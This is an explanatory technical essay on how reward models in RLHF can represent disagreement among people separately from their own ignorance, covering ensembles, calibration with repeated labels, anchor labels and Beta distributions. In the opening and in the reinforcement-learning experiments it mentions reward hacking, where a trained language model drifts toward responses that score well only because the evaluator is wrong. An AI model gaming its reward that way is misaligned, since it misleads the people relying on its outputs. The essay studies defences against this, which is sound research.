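# Representing an evaluator's ignorance beyond a single Gaussian reward distribution

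## What a reward model can be unsure about

Developers train chatbots and other language models partly on scores from a second AI system, called an evaluator. The evaluator is usually either a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to give each response to a prompt a numerical score, or a language-model judge, which is an ordinary language model instructed to grade responses. Evaluators stand in for people, whose judgments are too slow and expensive to collect for every response in training. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its well-known weakness is "reward hacking", in which the language model drifts toward whatever scores highly, including responses that score well only because the evaluator is wrong about them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats reward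 hacking as the bottleneck of RLHF.

A natural remedy is to attach a measure of uncertainty to each score, so that training can discount the doubtful ones. A score may be doubtful because people disagree about the response, or because the evaluator doesn't know enough to predict what people would think of it. A common scheme represents both kinds of doubt with Gaussian distributions, or bell curves. Developers train several copies of a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response instead of one number, then compare the copies. Other researchers prefer distributions over probabilities, or sets of distributions, because they think a single bell curve can't distinguish the two kinds of doubt. The strength of that objection depends on what a reward model learns from.

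### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is usually a pile of pairwise comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

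P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73 percent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

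Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. The scale therefore has no natural zero, which will cause trouble for ensembles. The probability in the formula is a forecast of the next vote, not a degree of confidence. It is one half when a large sample of people has split evenly, and also when the network has no basis for ranking the two responses and happens to score them alike. Hahami and colleagues say that such single-number models provide no uncertainty at all.

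The single number also combines different people's preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the model, most obviously who the annotator is. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little, while the students who need the grant lose a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of this sort ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes that a response wins against all the others. This is a respectable voting rule, but the resulting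 score doesn't show that there were two groups.

### Disagreement and ignorance

From here on, "disagreement" means variation in what people prefer that remains however much the evaluator learns (aleatoric uncertainty). "Ignorance" means the evaluator's own lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two people, one about to toss a fair coin and the other, who speaks no Swahili, guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail. Both might put the odds at even, but only the second person can get rid of the uncertainty by looking up the answer.

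*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes most annotator disagreement in two datasets to taste or unclear prompts rather than carelessness, so such disagreement deserves its own category. Both datasets kept each annotator's separate judgment. Annotators disagreed on about 39 percent of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, and the researchers read samples of these by hand to find the causes. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. People who want a short answer and people who want a thorough one will keep disagreeing about that pair.

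Suppose a thousand people have judged response S, and half approved and half disapproved. If approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, the scores have mean 0 and variance 1. Response U is of a kind that nobody has judged, such as a poem in a language missing from the training data. With nothing specific to go on, a sensible model bases its prediction for U on the scores of responses in general. If those scores also have mean 0 and variance 1, the model should output that mean and variance for U, so a single Gaussian can describe S and U identically.

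The two should nevertheless be treated differently. Another thousand votes on S would barely move the estimate, since the first thousand already put the approval rate between about 47 and 53 percent, but ten votes on U might show that nearly everyone likes it. Several schemes against reward hacking lower each response's reward in proportion to its variance. They would penalize S and U equally, although the evaluator knows nothing about U and has almost nothing left to learn about S. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, insisted that knowing two chances to be equal is different from not knowing them.

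The line between the two categories is less firm than it looks in the example. Suppose the 500 people who liked S all turn out to be programmers. An evaluator given the annotator's occupation could then predict each vote, so the disagreement would become something it could learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that both kinds of uncertainty depend on the inputs and the class of models under consideration. "However much the evaluator learns" must therefore mean "however much it learns with the inputs it has."

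Whether more data reduces a model's ignorance depends on which data is added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small constructed case. All the training examples are of one kind, and their labels are fair coin flips. The label of a second kind depends on a hidden fact that the first kind carries no information about. A model can train on a million examples of the first kind and remain exactly as ignorant about the second, yet one label of the second kind would remove that ignorance. Young proved from this that ignorance as the standard formulas measure it can differ completely from uncertainty that shrinks with more training data, though the field commonly treats them as the same.

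U is close to such a case. More votes on familiar English prose may not reduce uncertainty about a poem in an unseen language, while a few votes on similar poems may reduce it a lot. Real responses are rarely so unrelated to one another. Young also analyzed the case where a small fraction of the training data comes from the second kind, with informative but noisy labels. Ignorance then shrinks, but if the fraction is one in ten thousand, it takes roughly ten thousand examples to shrink much.

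### Splitting the variance with an ensemble

An ensemble is several models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights and sometimes on different samples of the data. Their predictions should agree where the data determine the answer and vary where the data leave it open. Ensembles are the most common way to estimate ignorance in reward models, according to the comparison of methods in *RewardUQ* (2026). If each member outputs a Gaussian, the ensemble can represent both kinds of uncertainty. For instance, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) estimates disagreement among raters from each member's variance, and ignorance from the differences between three members. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also uses an ensemble to estimate ignorance, but takes disagreement directly from the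 spread of several human ratings.

The arithmetic behind the Gaussian version is the law of total variance, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied to neural networks for this purpose:

total variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The decomposition follows from calculating the variance of a score drawn from the Gaussian of a randomly chosen member. If a member has mean m and variance v, the average square of its draws is v + m². The variance of the score is therefore the average of v + m² over the members, minus the square of the average m. This equals the average of the v's plus the variance of the means, because the variance of the means is the average of the m²'s minus the square of the average m. The average of the v's is uncertainty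 that each member would have even if it were the right model, so it counts as disagreement. The variance of the means exists only because the members differ, so it counts as ignorance.

Here is how an ensemble of three could describe the two responses:

| | Members' means | Members' variances | Disagreement | Ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| U | −1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

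For S, the members agree on everything, so all the variance is disagreement among people. For U, the members' means scatter around 0 with variance (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, so two thirds of the total variance is ignorance. The remaining third is the members' common guess at how much people would disagree about a response like U. Both totals are still 1, as they were for the single Gaussian, but each is now divided into disagreement and ignorance.

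So a single Gaussian can't separate disagreement from ignorance, but several Gaussians can in principle. Whether the models people actually train match the table is still an empirical question.

The variance of the members' means can be an unreliable measure of ignorance, partly because ensembles are small. Reward-model ensembles typically have between three and ten members, and Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71 percent. Their formula, the square root of 2/(K − 1) for K members, gives an error of 100 percent with three. Even the choice of divisor matters at this size. Practitioners often divide by K − 1 instead of K, which would raise the ignorance in U from 2/3 to 1, and the parts would no longer add up to the total. Another problem is that the Bradley-Terry scale has no fixed zero. One member could score every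 response five points higher than the others do while predicting exactly the same votes, and the variance of the means would count that offset as ignorance on every response. Developers can fix this, for example by adding a term to the training loss that pulls scores toward zero, as *RewardUQ* does.

A deeper worry is that an ensemble's scatter may reflect how its developers trained it more than its ignorance. Young analyzed two extremes. When training drives every member to the same best prediction, the scatter falls to zero even if ignorance remains. In Young's experiments, it fell about a thousandfold while the real ignorance stayed flat. When each member instead fits one fixed dataset perfectly, the scatter comes from the random starting weights, and a training setting controls its size. In the first case, all three members could return mean 0 and variance 1 for U, and the ensemble would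 describe U exactly as it describes S.

A single Gaussian also describes disagreement poorly when people are split, because it has only one peak. For S, that peak is at 0, but half the people are at +1 and half at −1. A mixture of several Gaussians could place a peak at each group's position. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Multi-Expert Interval Targets* (2026) uses such a mixture in a setting where experts give ranges instead of votes. Its version of the law has three terms, for the spread within each Gaussian, between Gaussians and between ensemble members. The second term could learn from the experts' differences only on items with at least two labels. Many preference datasets publish only one aggregated verdict for each pair, so they provide little data for training a disagreement term.

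Still, a variance fitted to several people's votes does capture some of their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell pairs on which annotators strongly diverged from pairs on which they agreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A Gaussian reward model trained on all the annotators' judgments scored 0.62 and 0.58 on the two datasets. It is still far from a reliable detector, and the test covers only disagreement.

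### The same split in bits

When the thing to predict is a vote and not a score, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy. A vote with probability p of going one way has entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the result is certain. Depeweg and colleagues derived the matching decomposition:

total entropy = average of the members' entropies + mutual information

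The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction. The mutual information is how much seeing the vote would reveal, on average, about which member is right. It is large when members disagree and zero when they agree, as *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) notes, so it measures ignorance.

Suppose S and U each face a rival response whose score every member fixes at 0. For S, all three members put the chance of winning at one half, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it disagreement. For U, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the members' means alone gives chances of 27, 50 and 73 percent. These average to one half, so the total is again 1 bit. The members' own entropies are 0.84, 1 and 0.84 bits, which average 0.89, leaving 0.11 bits of ignorance.

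With the same three members, ignorance makes up two thirds of the uncertainty about U but only about a ninth of the uncertainty about the vote, as measured by entropy. Most of the drop comes from switching from the score to the vote, since applying the law of total variance to the vote also gives a small share, 14 percent. The Bradley-Terry formula treats every vote as partly a matter of chance, and this chance is counted as disagreement. So "most of this evaluator's uncertainty is ignorance" means little until one knows what the evaluator was predicting, and a threshold that works for scores won't carry over to votes.

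*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains why there are two versions by defining uncertainty as the loss one expects after making the best available prediction. This expected loss is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a single guess, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic penalty on a stated probability. The choice depends on what the prediction is for, and neither is the true measure. The paper also gives a warning that applies to both responses. With finite data, the two terms only estimate how much uncertainty would remain with unlimited data and how much would go away, and the estimates can be badly off.

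### Distributions over probabilities, and sets of them

The two main alternatives to the Gaussian scheme work with the probability of approval itself. A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over probabilities, such as the share of people who approve of a response. For S it would be a narrow spike at one half, and for U it might be flat from 0 to 1. One can estimate such a distribution from the members of an ensemble, or train a single network, called an evidential network, to output its parameters.

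A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as compatible with the evidence. It is usually closed and convex, where convex means that any blend of two members is also a member. For S, the set might contain every share of approval from 47 to 53 percent, and for U, every share from 0 to 100 percent. Unlike a second-order distribution, a credal set doesn't rank any of these shares as more likely than the others.

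## What can be proved about learning disagreement from preference labels

Suppose an evaluator learns from yes-or-no votes what people think of a large collection of responses. In a "split" world, people divide evenly on every response. In a "unanimous" world, everyone approves of half the responses and rejects the rest, but the evaluator can't tell which are which. The best forecast for any response is a 50 percent chance of approval in both worlds. The uncertainty in that forecast comes entirely from disagreement among people in the split world, and entirely from the evaluator's ignorance in the unanimous world.

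If the data contain one vote per response, the evaluator can't tell the split world from the unanimous one. In both, half the votes are approvals, in no pattern the evaluator can detect. More responses or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the two worlds produce any given dataset with the same probability. A second vote from a different person does help, because two votes on the same response always agree in the unanimous world but agree only half the time in the split world. Twenty responses with two votes each would almost always be enough to tell the worlds apart, since the chance of twenty agreements in the split world is about one in a million.

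Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate this with doctors who judge from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use coins that may all be fair or may be biased in opposite directions. With only one label per input, the only way to distinguish the two cases is to assume something about how the true probabilities vary between inputs. Ensembles and Bayesian methods make such assumptions, and Johnson and colleagues point out that these methods can become very confident in a wrong answer when the assumption is false.

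*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines "epistemic calibration" for models that output a second-order distribution. It requires that, among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the share of positive labels equals that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because two groups with the same mean but different spreads must each have a share of positive labels equal to that mean. But an evaluator that outputs a flat distribution from 0 to 1 for every response meets the criterion in both worlds, and so does one that always outputs a spike at one half. Hoarau proved that in a model that meets the criterion, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean already carries. A check on single labels can therefore reveal that the spread predicts approval beyond what the mean predicts, but not whether the spread is the right size.

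### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues turned the two-vote idea into a general definition. Responses form a group if the evaluator outputs the same second-order distribution for them. Each response has a true approval rate, the share of all people who would approve of it. The evaluator is "higher-order calibrated" if, in every group, the distribution it outputs is the actual distribution of those rates. To meet this definition, it must put all its weight on one half in the split world, and half its weight on 0 and half on 1 in the unanimous world.

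Ahdritz and colleagues proved that if an evaluator is higher-order calibrated, the disagreement term in the previous section's entropy formula equals the average true disagreement in the group, and the ignorance term measures how widely the true approval rates vary within it. This follows because both terms are averages over the predicted distribution, which is the true one by the definition of higher-order calibration. The proof needs no assumption about how approval rates depend on the responses. Conversely, an evaluator whose disagreement estimates are right under every concave measure of uncertainty must be higher-order calibrated.

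The guarantee is about group averages, so an evaluator can satisfy it without being useful. An evaluator that outputs the same distribution for every response can satisfy it perfectly if that distribution matches the whole collection. The guarantee also covers only responses drawn from the same source as the calibration data. It therefore doesn't cover U, the poem in an unseen language, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave detecting out-of-distribution inputs as an open question.

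We can observe votes but not true approval rates, so the practical version of the definition uses "k-snapshots", which are k independent labels on the same item. An evaluator is kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts how often each tally of k votes occurs in each group. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration. As k grows, it slowly approaches the full definition. For yes-or-no votes, the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many votes per item.

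Two votes are nevertheless enough for one common measure of disagreement. If a response has approval rate p, two votes on it differ with probability 2p(1 − p). When approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, the variance of a vote is 4p(1 − p), exactly twice as much. The average disagreement in a group is therefore twice the share of responses on which two voters differ, and subtracting it from the total variance leaves the ignorance. Here is the calculation for three groups that all receive a forecast of 50 percent:

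| True approval rates in the group | Pairs of votes that differ | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Half 80%, half 20% | 32% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

In general, k votes determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. Variance depends only on the first two. Entropy isn't a polynomial in p, so estimating it closely takes more votes.

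### Getting there, and what it costs

Ahdritz and colleagues describe two ways to obtain such an evaluator. The first is to train it from the start on snapshots, using an ordinary classification loss and treating each possible tally as a separate class. The second is to correct a trained model's output without retraining it. Developers group responses with nearly the same forecast, say 60 to 65 percent, sample responses from the group, gather k votes on each, and replace the single forecast with the collection of vote shares they observe.

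The number of items that the correction needs in each group grows with the number of possible tallies. There are at most ℓ^k tallies for k labels that can each take ℓ values. Votes between two responses need fewer items because k votes have only k + 1 possible tallies, whereas five ratings on a seven-point scale have 462. The general guarantee is also very conservative. It requires about 74,000 responses with two votes each, in every group, to estimate the variance measure of disagreement within 0.1 of the truth with 95 percent confidence. Counting the pairs that differ would take about 400, by the formula pollsters use for a margin of error.

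The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles with at least 50 human labels each. Ahdritz and colleagues trained an image classifier on ordinary single-label data, sorted images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, and corrected the classifier with half of CIFAR-10H. They used the other half to measure the gap between estimated and actual average disagreement in each image's group. The mean gap was 0.501 with one label per image, 0.307 with two, 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble of eight classifiers, trained without any second labels, had a mean gap of 0.308, about the same as the two-label method.

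The absolute sizes of the gaps are puzzling. The average disagreement among annotators in the paper is 0.17, so a method that reported no disagreement for any image would have a gap of only 0.17, smaller than the ensemble's. The steady improvement with k is stronger evidence than any single figure.

A second test used FER+, about 36,000 photographs of faces with ten judgments each of the emotion shown. The gap started at 0.615, about the size of the average disagreement (0.6). Correcting a trained model reduced it to 0.349 with two labels and 0.139 with four. Training on snapshots from the start reduced it less, to 0.418 and 0.355. The correction improves with k because it estimates disagreement from the entropy of each item's tally, and small tallies understate disagreement. A single vote always has zero entropy. In the split world, two votes agree half the time, so their average entropy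 is half a bit, while the true entropy is one bit.

Learning the whole distribution is harder than learning average disagreement. In a simulation with coins of known bias, Ahdritz and colleagues used 5,000 ten-label snapshots to correct a model. The distance between its predicted distributions and the true ones was then 0.40, compared with 0.96 for uninformed guesses and a maximum of 1.

The proofs also require independent labels. If the second annotator copies the first, a divided population looks unanimous, and the evaluator will mistake disagreement for ignorance. Asking the same person twice would have a similar effect. Some labels, such as a patient's eventual outcome, can't be repeated, but a developer can always ask another person which response is better. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to divide a fixed budget between more votes per item and more items, which developers collecting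 preferences would most want to know.

### Letting the model peek

Johnson and colleagues had already worked out the two-label case earlier in 2024, from a different starting point. They train a model to predict two people's answers to the same question, and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. If the model already has the right probabilities, the first answer is of no use to it. If it has lumped together questions with different answers, the first answer is a clue. Johnson and colleagues call using this clue "cheating", and measure ignorance by how much a model cheats. For a yes-or-no question, the variance of the true approval rate around the forecast is

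P(yes) × [P(second yes, given first yes) − P(yes)]

In the split world this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. In the unanimous world it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. For the group with rates of 80 and 20 percent, a first approval raises the chance of a second to 68 percent, so it is 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09. Multiplying these values by four converts them to the scale of +1 and −1 votes and gives the ignorance column in the table above.

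Johnson and colleagues proved that making calibrated predictions of label pairs is equivalent to reporting the correct mean and covariance of the true probabilities in each group. For yes-or-no labels, they also showed how to build informative confidence intervals for the true probability even when the model is badly calibrated, as long as some held-out items have two labels. This is impossible without further assumptions if each item has only one label.

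Their one-dimensional example shows why this matters for ensembles. The true probability had both slow and fast variation, and the models couldn't fit the fast part. With plenty of data, an ensemble converged on the same wrong curve and estimated almost no uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method, did the same. An evidential network gave high uncertainty in a region it had fitted well. The variance from pair prediction tracked the actual squared error, including where the model was wrong. It also beat existing methods on CIFAR-10H.

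### The missing scale of a Gaussian reward model

All of this concerns models that predict votes. A Gaussian reward model predicts scores, and it has a further problem that remains even if developers know every preference probability exactly. Suppose that people's scores for response A have mean m and standard deviation s, and likewise for B. The difference between two independent Gaussian scores is also Gaussian, so

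P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927.

Adding a constant to every mean in a Gaussian reward model doesn't change the predicted vote probabilities, as with Bradley-Terry. Neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, because the number cancels. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state both facts as a proposition in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and conclude that votes between responses can't identify a Gaussian reward model. Bradley-Terry avoids the second ambiguity only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

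The ambiguity is a single scale shared by the whole model, so the responses' deviations can't be chosen independently. Suppose A has mean 3 and deviation 2, and B has mean 1 and deviation 1. A then wins 81 percent of the time. Doubling all four numbers leaves this at 81 percent, but doubling only A's deviation lowers it to 69. Raising A's mean to about 4.7 would restore the 81 percent, but it would change A's other comparisons. A response C with mean 5 and deviation 1, for example, would beat A 53 percent of the time instead of 81. Enough comparisons among enough responses therefore determine whether people disagree more about A than about B, and by what factor. The exception is a set of responses with equal means, where every probability is one half whatever the deviations are.

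Actual data provide less information than this. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the votes alone would allow a separate reward scale for each prompt. If a prompt has only two responses, their votes give one probability, which is not enough to determine two means and two standard deviations. The values for different prompts are linked only because the same network weights must produce all of them.

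Whether the missing scale matters depends on how developers use the standard deviation. Ranking responses by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation is safe, because rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. Several schemes against reward hacking instead subtract a multiple of the variance, and rescaling can then change the ranking. With a penalty of a quarter of the variance, A scores 3 − 1 = 2 and B scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so A ranks higher. Tripling every mean and standard deviation leaves all predicted votes the same, but A then scores 9 − 9 = 0 and B scores 3 − 2.25 = 0.75, so B ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on a scale that the votes cannot determine. Differences in scale among the members of an ensemble also inflate its measured ignorance, as differences in offset do.

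The same trade-off arises in models that attach the variation to annotators instead of responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) gives each annotator a scale that depends on context, such as who the annotator is. An annotator with a large positive scale reliably picks the response with the higher reward, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the worse one. Doubling every annotator's scale and halving every reward would leave the votes unchanged, so the votes alone can't fix the units here either. Liu, Lu and Sun identify the joint estimation of scale and reward as the difficulty this flexibility adds.

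### Two anchors

The solution that Fang and colleagues propose is to ask about single responses as well as pairs. An "anchor" is a fixed quality threshold, and an anchor label records whether a response's score reaches it. Two thresholds sort responses into something like bad, normal and good. Let the thresholds be t₁ < t₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response's score reaches them. Under the Gaussian model,

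q₁ = Φ((m − t₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((m − t₂)/s)

Write z₁ and z₂ for the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to q₁ and q₂, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then m − t₁ = s·z₁ and m − t₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes m:

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds of −1 and 1, if 84 percent of one response's scores reach the lower threshold and 16 percent reach the upper, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1, so s = 2/2 = 1 and m = −1 + 1 = 0. If the shares for a second response are 69 and 31 percent, then z₁ is about 0.5 and z₂ about −0.5, so s = 2/1 = 2 and m = −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. The two responses have the same average score, but the second's scores are twice as spread out, a difference that a Bradley-Terry score couldn't express.

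One threshold wouldn't be enough, because multiplying every mean's distance from it and every standard deviation by the same factor would leave the anchor probabilities and the votes unchanged. The thresholds also have to be well placed, because thresholds that are too close together give nearly the same information, and ones that are too extreme give almost every response the same label.

The variance that this method recovers describes disagreement among people, and the model has no separate output for its own ignorance. The method also still has the problem of the two worlds. The formula assumes the true anchor probabilities of each response, but the training data contain only one set of anchor labels per response, so the network has to estimate those probabilities from responses that look similar to it. Suppose half of the responses in a group have a mean score of 1 and half have a mean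 of −1, all with a true standard deviation of 1, and the network can't tell the two halves apart. About 74 percent of the group's scores reach the lower threshold and 26 percent reach the upper one, so the formula returns a standard deviation of about 1.56, in which the excess over 1 comes from the model's ignorance but is counted as disagreement.

Fang and colleagues also proved a rate at which the estimated means and deviations approach the true ones. The rate depends on the size of the smaller dataset, votes or anchors, and is slow when the model must consider many features of a response. With ten features and moderately smooth functions, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. In simulations where the true means and deviations were known, the anchored model recovered both, while a Gaussian model trained on votes alone did not. The anchored model still did better when the researchers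 corrupted up to 40 percent of the anchor labels.

### The anchor experiments

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four real-text datasets with several votes per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not from people. The researchers discarded pairs with evenly split votes, the clearest cases of disagreement, from all four datasets.

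None of the datasets came with suitable anchor labels, so the researchers made them by scoring every response with another AI system and setting thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The scores came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. Each judge gives a response a single score, so these labels contain no variation among people, and any spread the trained model learns from them comes from its own inability to predict that score. Only the votes comparing responses carry information about human disagreement.

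RewardBench is a benchmark on which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. These are the percentages correct for the smallest models tested, with about a billion parameters:

| Training data | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority verdict | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
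| HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

Anchors from Skywork gave the best or joint best result on every dataset, though by less than half a point on PersonalLLM. Anchors from the DeepSeek judges sometimes did not improve on the better Bradley-Terry model. Results for larger models were also mixed. For three-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer3, anchors raised accuracy from 79.4 percent for Bradley-Terry to as much as 83.8 percent. For eight-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer2, the plain Gaussian model scored 88.2 percent and the anchored models scored between 87.6 and 88.8 percent. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the three-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 59.3 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors.

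Fixing the scale can't by itself explain the gains, because accuracy depends only on the predicted preference probabilities, which are the same at every scale. More likely, the anchor labels add information about quality. Skywork scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench, far above any of the models trained with its scores, and the Bradley-Terry and Gaussian models in the comparison were trained without them. The anchored models don't merely copy their judges, though, since the 83.8 percent result used anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which itself scores only 81.7 percent.

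Fang and colleagues also report that means and deviations were strongly correlated in the plain Gaussian model and less so when anchors were added. They take this as a sign that the model with anchors has separated quality from uncertainty. That separation should lower the correlation, but the correlation would also fall if the deviation had come to track something unrelated to how people vote.

The reward models were also tested on choosing answers. A small language model wrote up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, a reward model picked one, and a larger reward model graded the choice in place of a human. Anchored models chose best, and they did better still when they ranked answers by a low quantile of the predicted score instead of the mean. Using a low quantile penalizes answers with a large predicted deviation. The scale also doesn't affect this ranking, so the improvement is evidence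 that the learned deviation is useful, whatever it measures. In full reinforcement learning, the plain Gaussian model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts soon led to reward hacking, while training with the anchored models remained stable. Scale may matter more here, because the reward is weighed against a fixed penalty for drifting away from the original model.

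## Second-order distributions and evidential networks

Anchor labels fix the scale of a Gaussian reward model's spread, but the model still has no separate output for ignorance. A second-order distribution provides one. For yes-or-no votes, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which describes an evaluator's beliefs about a response's approval rate p. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and a and b behave like counts of approvals and disapprovals. The mean is a/(a + b), and the distribution concentrates more tightly around it as a + b grows.

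Beta(500, 500) suits S, the response on which a thousand people split evenly, and Beta(1, 1), which is flat from 0 to 1, suits U, the poem in a language missing from the training data. Both have a mean of one half, so under either one the next vote is equally likely to be approval or disapproval. But Beta(500, 500) puts 95 percent of its weight on approval rates between 47 and 53 percent, while Beta(1, 1) spreads the same weight from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. This difference affects how far new votes move the mean. Nine approvals and one disapproval turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 83 percent. The same ten votes turn Beta(500, 500) into Beta(509, 501), with a mean that still rounds to 50 percent.

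### Classes and scores

When annotators choose among several labels, such as bad, normal and good, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta. Dir(m₁, …, m_K) has one parameter for each label, and its density is proportional to θ₁^(m₁−1) × … × θ_K^(m_K−1), where θ_k is the share of people who would choose label k. With two labels it is the Beta distribution again. Write M for the sum of the parameters and q_k = m_k/M for the expected share of label k. The variance of whether the next label is k then splits into

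disagreement = q_k(1 − q_k) × M/(M + 1)

ignorance = q_k(1 − q_k) × 1/(M + 1)

Ignorance therefore makes up a fraction 1/(M + 1) of the variance for every label. This is about a thousandth for S and a third for U. The fraction for U is only a third, even though its distribution is flat, because most approval rates between 0 and 1 involve a good deal of disagreement, so an evaluator that considers them all equally likely expects people to disagree. An evaluator that was certain everyone would vote alike, but didn't know which way, would need a and b close to zero.

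*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) recommends splitting uncertainty label by label, using either variance or entropy. Measured by entropy, the 1 bit of uncertainty about a vote on U consists of 0.72 bits of disagreement and 0.28 bits of ignorance, while for S ignorance is under a thousandth of a bit. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives a similar pair of measures for other losses. All these formulas take the second-order distribution as given, so their results can be no more reliable than that distribution.

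For numerical scores, the counterpart is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which is a distribution over Gaussians. It has four parameters. The best guess at the mean score is γ, and β sets the size of the variance. The other two, ν and α, say how much evidence lies behind the guesses at the mean and the variance. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, liken ν and 2α to numbers of imaginary measurements. The formulas are

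disagreement = expected variance of the scores = β/(α − 1)

ignorance = variance of the mean score = β/(ν(α − 1))

The parameters γ = 0, ν = 1000, α = 501 and β = 500 describe S, with disagreement 1 and ignorance 0.001. The parameters γ = 0, ν = 1/2, α = 3 and β = 2/3 describe U, with disagreement 1/3 and ignorance 2/3, the same split as in the example of three Gaussian models.

### Where the concentration comes from

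In the Bayesian approach, the prior and the observed counts determine the concentration. An evaluator that starts with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior and sees 500 approvals and 500 disapprovals ends up with Beta(501, 501), which is nearly the distribution for S above. An evaluator that has seen no votes on responses like U stays at Beta(1, 1).

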